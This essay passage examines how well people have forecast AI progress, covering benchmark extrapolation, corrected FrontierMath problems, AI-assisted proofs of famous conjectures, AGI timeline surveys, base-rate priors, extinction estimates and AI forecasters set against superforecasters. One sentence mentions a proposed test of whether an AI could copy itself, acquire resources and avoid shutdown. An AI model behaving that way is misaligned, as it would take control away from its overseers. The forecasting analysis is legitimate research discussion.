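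If a model's odds of success double every six months from a score of 10%, its next scores will be 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 10% to 18% and adds about eight points every six months expects 43% two years after the first score, when the model will score 64%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 47% to 64% and adds 17 points every six months expects 98% a year later, when the model will score 88%. Extrapolating scores in a straight line therefore makes forecasts too low early in a benchmark's life and can make them too high later. This may be part of what happened with SWE-bench Verified, since some respondents to the AI Digest argued that scores approach the maximum quickly once they begin to climb.

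Measuring errors in odds instead of percentage points also changes which forecasts look worst. Respondents were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low on OSWorld, but in odds both forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.75. The Cybench forecast was off by a factor of 2.8.

A forecaster who extrapolates in odds still has to choose where the trend begins. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 knows that the best FrontierMath score is 40.7% and wants to predict the best score at the end of 2026. For the end of 2024, the forecaster could use either 2%, the score before o3, or 24%, the score after it.

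| Score a year earlier | Extending the points | Extending the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

The outcome was 94% by September. Using the odds and the lower starting point gave the right answer, but a forecaster could have defended any of the four figures, because the two starting points were only one announcement apart. A single yearly change is also far too little data for Farmer and Lafond's error formula.

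Combining benchmarks gives a longer series, because a single benchmark can't distinguish between models that all fail it or all pass it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and finds that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units, for a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive. The forecast doesn't account for the causes of the trend, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up.

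### When the benchmark itself changes

Better models account for only part of FrontierMath's jump from about 40% to 94% in nine months. Mathematicians write and check the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, once estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in 20 had errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

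When the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem is marked wrong, so fixing the answers raises scores. The size of the increase depends on how many of the errors had this effect. If all 147 flawed problems had been impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version, and the 40.7% score at the end of 2025 would have meant solving 70% of the sound problems. The odds of solving a problem would then have risen about 7-fold from that point to September 2026, compared with 23-fold if none of the errors had affected scores. The actual increase is probably in between. Progress was fast in either case, but a trend fitted through both versions will overstate it.

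The flaws also made some forecasts impossible to meet. If even a tenth of the old version's recorded answers were wrong, no model could have scored the 97% that Todd forecast for 2030, however good it was.

METR's measure changed in 2026 too. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of its doubling time partly because the new version showed a faster trend than the old one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, so they now also extrapolate revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programming.

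LiveCodeBench Pro regularly replaces its problems, so the institute had to decide how to resolve its panel's question across different sets. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the institute ruled that the question would resolve at 33% or higher even if scores on later sets were lower. Forecasters are therefore predicting the best score on any set. Suppose each set has 15 problems and a model solves a third of such problems on average. The model has a 20% chance of solving at least seven (47%) on any one set, and a 60% chance of doing so on at least one of four sets. A forecaster who knew the model's average exactly and forecast 33% would probably be too low.

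## What can be forecast about AI events that have no trend line?

Forecasters can extend the trend in a benchmark score or a company's revenue because each gets a new value every few months. There is no such series for some of the AI events that people most want to forecast, such as an AI system solving a famous mathematical problem, matching people at every kind of work, or causing human extinction. Each of these either has happened or hasn't, so until it does, the only data are the years in which it didn't happen.

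### Famous mathematical problems

Some of these forecasts in mathematics now have outcomes. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the Millennium Prize Problems since 2000.

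In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel of experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter putting the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. Todd's forecast was 7% by December 2027.

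Both 2026 solutions came sooner than nearly everyone expected. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. It was the second Millennium problem anyone had solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day.

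Alpöge wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of people compiled it within a day, and several independent programs checked it. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certify in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026) that the statement and the proof are both correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

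The researchers' forecast of 2054 implies almost the same chance for the near future as the other forecasts, though it looks much worse. If the chance is the same every year and the total reaches 50% after 30 years, the total after three years is about 7%, which is Todd's figure for the end of 2027. A forecaster could have got a similar number without considering AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, and at that rate the chance of another solution within three years is about 11%.

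A forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 when the event happens, and 7% gets 0.86. This miss alone would not discredit anyone, since some events given a 10% chance should happen. But the panel was also far too low on FrontierMath and competitive programming, and the three misses probably have the same cause. The outcome is somewhat better evidence about which panel members were right. An observer who had equal trust in the experts who gave 50% by 2030 and those who gave 10% should now favour the first group by 5 to 1.

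### From benchmark scores to open problems

Todd attributes the 7% to expecting FrontierMath scores to approach their maximum more slowly than they did, and to thinking that there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The first is an ordinary error about a trend. The second is harder to avoid, because nobody had data on that gap in 2025. Even a forecaster who knew that scores would reach 94% in September 2026 would have had to guess how high a score a model needs before it can solve problems that mathematicians have failed to solve.

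Failed attempts were also a poor guide. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a known result on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, which was a fair description of the August result. Yet AI had proved a weaker version by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and Alpöge released the full proof 102 days after Anthropic's announcement.

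AI's progress on open problems may now be starting to form a trend line. The FrontierMath project lists 49 unsolved research problems, sorted by how important a solution would be. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved five of them on its own and people working with AI had solved another five.

| Importance of a solution | Solved | Posed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 | 27% |
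| Solid result | 2 | 18 | 11% |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 | 33% |

The more important problems were not clearly harder for AI, although there were too few cases to conclude much. A forecaster who assumed that AI would move gradually from minor problems to famous ones would have expected slower progress than there was.

One mathematician made a good forecast by thinking about how people and machines find proofs. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published in May 2026 after an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, treats a proof as something a solver could reach through a sequence of hints. A plateau seemed likely only if AI explored the possible hints much less efficiently than people do. The mathematician saw no reason to think so, and bet that AI would soon solve many problems whose difficulty nobody could explain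 away afterwards. The bet proved right within months. But it had no date or probability, and it came after the first major result, when the evidence was already much stronger than in 2025.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but when many prominent people make bold predictions, a few will be right by luck.

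### Dates for human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work that people can, is harder to forecast because people disagree about what would count as AGI. The wording of the question can change the forecast date by decades.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 AI Impacts survey answered by 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. We can therefore tell that the answers are inconsistent without waiting for either date.

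The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The second form produces later dates.

The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each set of three and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The average is 35% and the median is 10%, so the choice between them could change the pooled date substantially.

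AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the 50% date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey went to a wider group of researchers, and ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. The size of the shift suggests that many of the earlier answers had little basis.

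The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a different problem with wording. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and asked members what share of the panel would later judge each scenario closest to reality. The average expert said 23% for the rapid scenario, in which AI could, for example, write prize-winning novels and outdo any software engineer. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after critics objected. The expected share of the panel would equal the chance of rapid progress only if the whole panel were sure to agree in 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, would also have answered 23%.

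One way to make a question about AGI resolvable is to name a judge. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The question will resolve, but forecasters have to predict one man's opinion as well as the technology.

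Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and define a narrower event. The *AI 2027* team forecasts the "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the team, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that in November the whole team expected it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. The team changed its forecast because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

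Forecasts should move when the news is surprising, and the team calls the speedup "very unexpected", so a large revision can be reasonable. But a forecast that moves by more than a year because of one very uncertain estimate could easily move back.

### What base rates alone give

A forecaster who distrusts all these opinions could rely only on the fact that nobody has built AGI yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If an event has failed to happen in n trials, and the forecaster began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

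Researchers have pursued human-level AI as an explicit goal since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes about 70 yearly trials without success. Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance (1.4%) of success in the next year and a 10/81 chance (about 12%) within the next ten years.

The rule has an odd consequence, though. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) that nobody should have been so confident at the start. Davidson lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/k, the chance of success in the next m years, after n years without it, is

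m/(k − 1 + n + m).

In Laplace's rule, k is 2. Davidson's central choice was a first-year chance of 1 in 300, which gives a 2.6% chance (10/379) over the next ten years.

Counting calendar years also treats a year of research in 1960 the same as a year now, although far more people and computing power are now at work. Davidson therefore also counted trials by the amount of research or computing. The table shows both approaches. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that the next ten years will contain as much effort as the past 70, so m is 70.

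| Chance assumed for the first year | Next ten years, each year equal | Next ten years, if they match all past effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 29% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson) | 2.6% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 6% |

Estimates of the chance of AGI range from under 1% to 50%, and they all use the fact that AGI has not happened in 70 years. That fact barely changes a forecast that started low. Davidson assumes a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, and 70 years without AGI lower the chance for the next year only to 1 in 370. The starting date also matters under Laplace's rule. If the count starts in 2012, when the current approach to AI took off, Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance of AGI in the next ten years, while Davidson's first-year chance gives 3.1%.

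Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with several kinds of ambitious goal, including resolving notable mathematical conjectures. AI has since changed how fast people resolve such conjectures. At the start of 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had gone 166 full years without a proof, so Laplace's rule gave a proof that year a chance of 1 in 168, or 0.6%. The rule could not take into account that AI had started work on the problem. For AGI too, a base rate is probably best used as a starting point, and only if the forecaster says how much later evidence should change it.

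### Estimates of extinction

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%. The two groups' estimates did not converge, even after months of debate.

Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey, again depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the answer format. In another survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people answering in percentages gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100. People answering in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000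 times lower. Most people have little practice with probabilities below 1%, and they tend to choose whole numbers on a percentage scale.

Ordinary scoring favours whoever gives the lowest probability of extinction, because nobody will be left to collect a reward if extinction happens. Organisers can therefore pay forecasters only for something indirect, such as how closely their forecasts match another group's under reciprocal scoring.

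### Looking for questions that would change minds

Even if no one can score a forecast for 2100, the two sides might agree on a nearer event that would show who was right. The institute looked for such events in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project reported in 2024 that brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After long discussion, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the most promising questions was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

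Such questions are hard to find because a sceptic's current 0.12% has to equal the average of her estimates if the event happens and if it doesn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she gives the event a 10% chance, her estimate afterwards can be at most 0.12%/10%, or 1.2%. For the event to raise her estimate to the other side's 20%, she must now give it a chance of 0.6% or less.

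The concerned group has a similar limit. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and would drop to 0.12% if a particular event failed to happen, must believe that nearly every route to catastrophe passes through that event and that the event has about a 20% chance or more of happening. Few near-term events meet these conditions, because people who worry about AI usually think the danger could develop in several ways and at several speeds. Two people who differ this much can therefore see the same events over a decade and still reasonably disagree.

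### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Relying on the tournament's best short-term forecasters would not clearly change its estimates of long-term risks. After 38 of the questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of those risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold clearly different views of the risks by 2100 from the least accurate quarter.

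The tournament results are still compatible with a modest correlation. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real relationship look weaker. But the results do show that a reader can't settle the argument by adopting the better forecasters' answer.

If that skill did carry over completely, the experts would deserve two to four times as much weight as the superforecasters, because they gave higher probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred. Equal weights give a chance of extinction from AI of about 1.7%, halfway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Giving the experts twice as much weight raises it to 2.1%, and four times as much raises it to 2.5%. These changes are small compared with the disagreement between the sceptics and the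 concerned group.

The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. It will then be possible to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of the long run from those who forecast less well. Accuracy over that period would be better evidence about whose long-run views to trust than accuracy over two or three years.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have themselves recently become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems forecast real events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters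 by their accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

Forecasters had expected this to happen later. In a survey published that February, the panel's median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

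Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of its ten best AI bots with ten professional forecasters. The scores below are the bot team's average per question relative to the professionals. Zero would mean they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
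| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the last gap is far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result depends on knowing which bots are good.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), partly because the models can now solve open mathematical problems. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support his new view.

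### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity between AI and superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise, so the benchmark probably understates what they can do. The institute that runs ForecastBench compares those scores with AI forecasts on later questions by adjusting for difficulty, and warns that this becomes less reliable over time.

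The company also says that professionals on Metaculus have led the bots "by a large margin" in every competition. That was true until mid-2025, but by spring 2026 the margin had nearly disappeared.

The objection that AI systems may copy market prices matters more for events without precedent. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. An AI system could therefore score well by repeating a human crowd's forecasts.

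*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 resolved forecasts to test whether entries on a forecasting benchmark did better than copying the market price. On the benchmark's market scale, answering 50% to every question scores 50, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a demonstrable improvement, scoring 76.6 and 75.6. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the human record is open to the same objection, that a good score may come from copying the market.

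The institute also runs its own standard models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models are simpler than the best entries, which search for news and combine several models, so their scores reveal little about Cassi's system. But they do show that a good score on market questions is weak evidence of how well an AI would forecast an event that no market has priced.

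Good Judgment adds the example of a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its explanations, the system relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but one event with a high probability in all three forecasts shows very little about who forecasts better.

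A single AI system can answer thousands of questions, which is enough to check whether events it puts at 5% or even 1% happen that often. A human expert would need many years to build such a record. But the questions would still be about things that happen regularly and soon. If an AI system proved well calibrated on elections and share prices, that record would not show whether its estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was accurate, and the same is true of the tournament's best participants.

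### Capabilities and politics

Long-run AI forecasting may require more than one skill. Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, argues that forecasters who are good at predicting AI capabilities tend to be weaker on politics. In the tournament, the experts did better on AI and the superforecasters did better on climate technology, where government policy and investment matter a great deal. This supports Nardo's argument only weakly, because it compares two groups on a few questions.

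If Nardo is right, a good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's forecasts of when AI will be able to do something, but a poor reason to trust their forecasts of how governments and companies will respond. The *AI 2027* team's November forecast doesn't cover those responses, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that condition, and a better judge of politics gives a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. That figure requires both forecasters' judgment, and neither has a record on an event of this kind.
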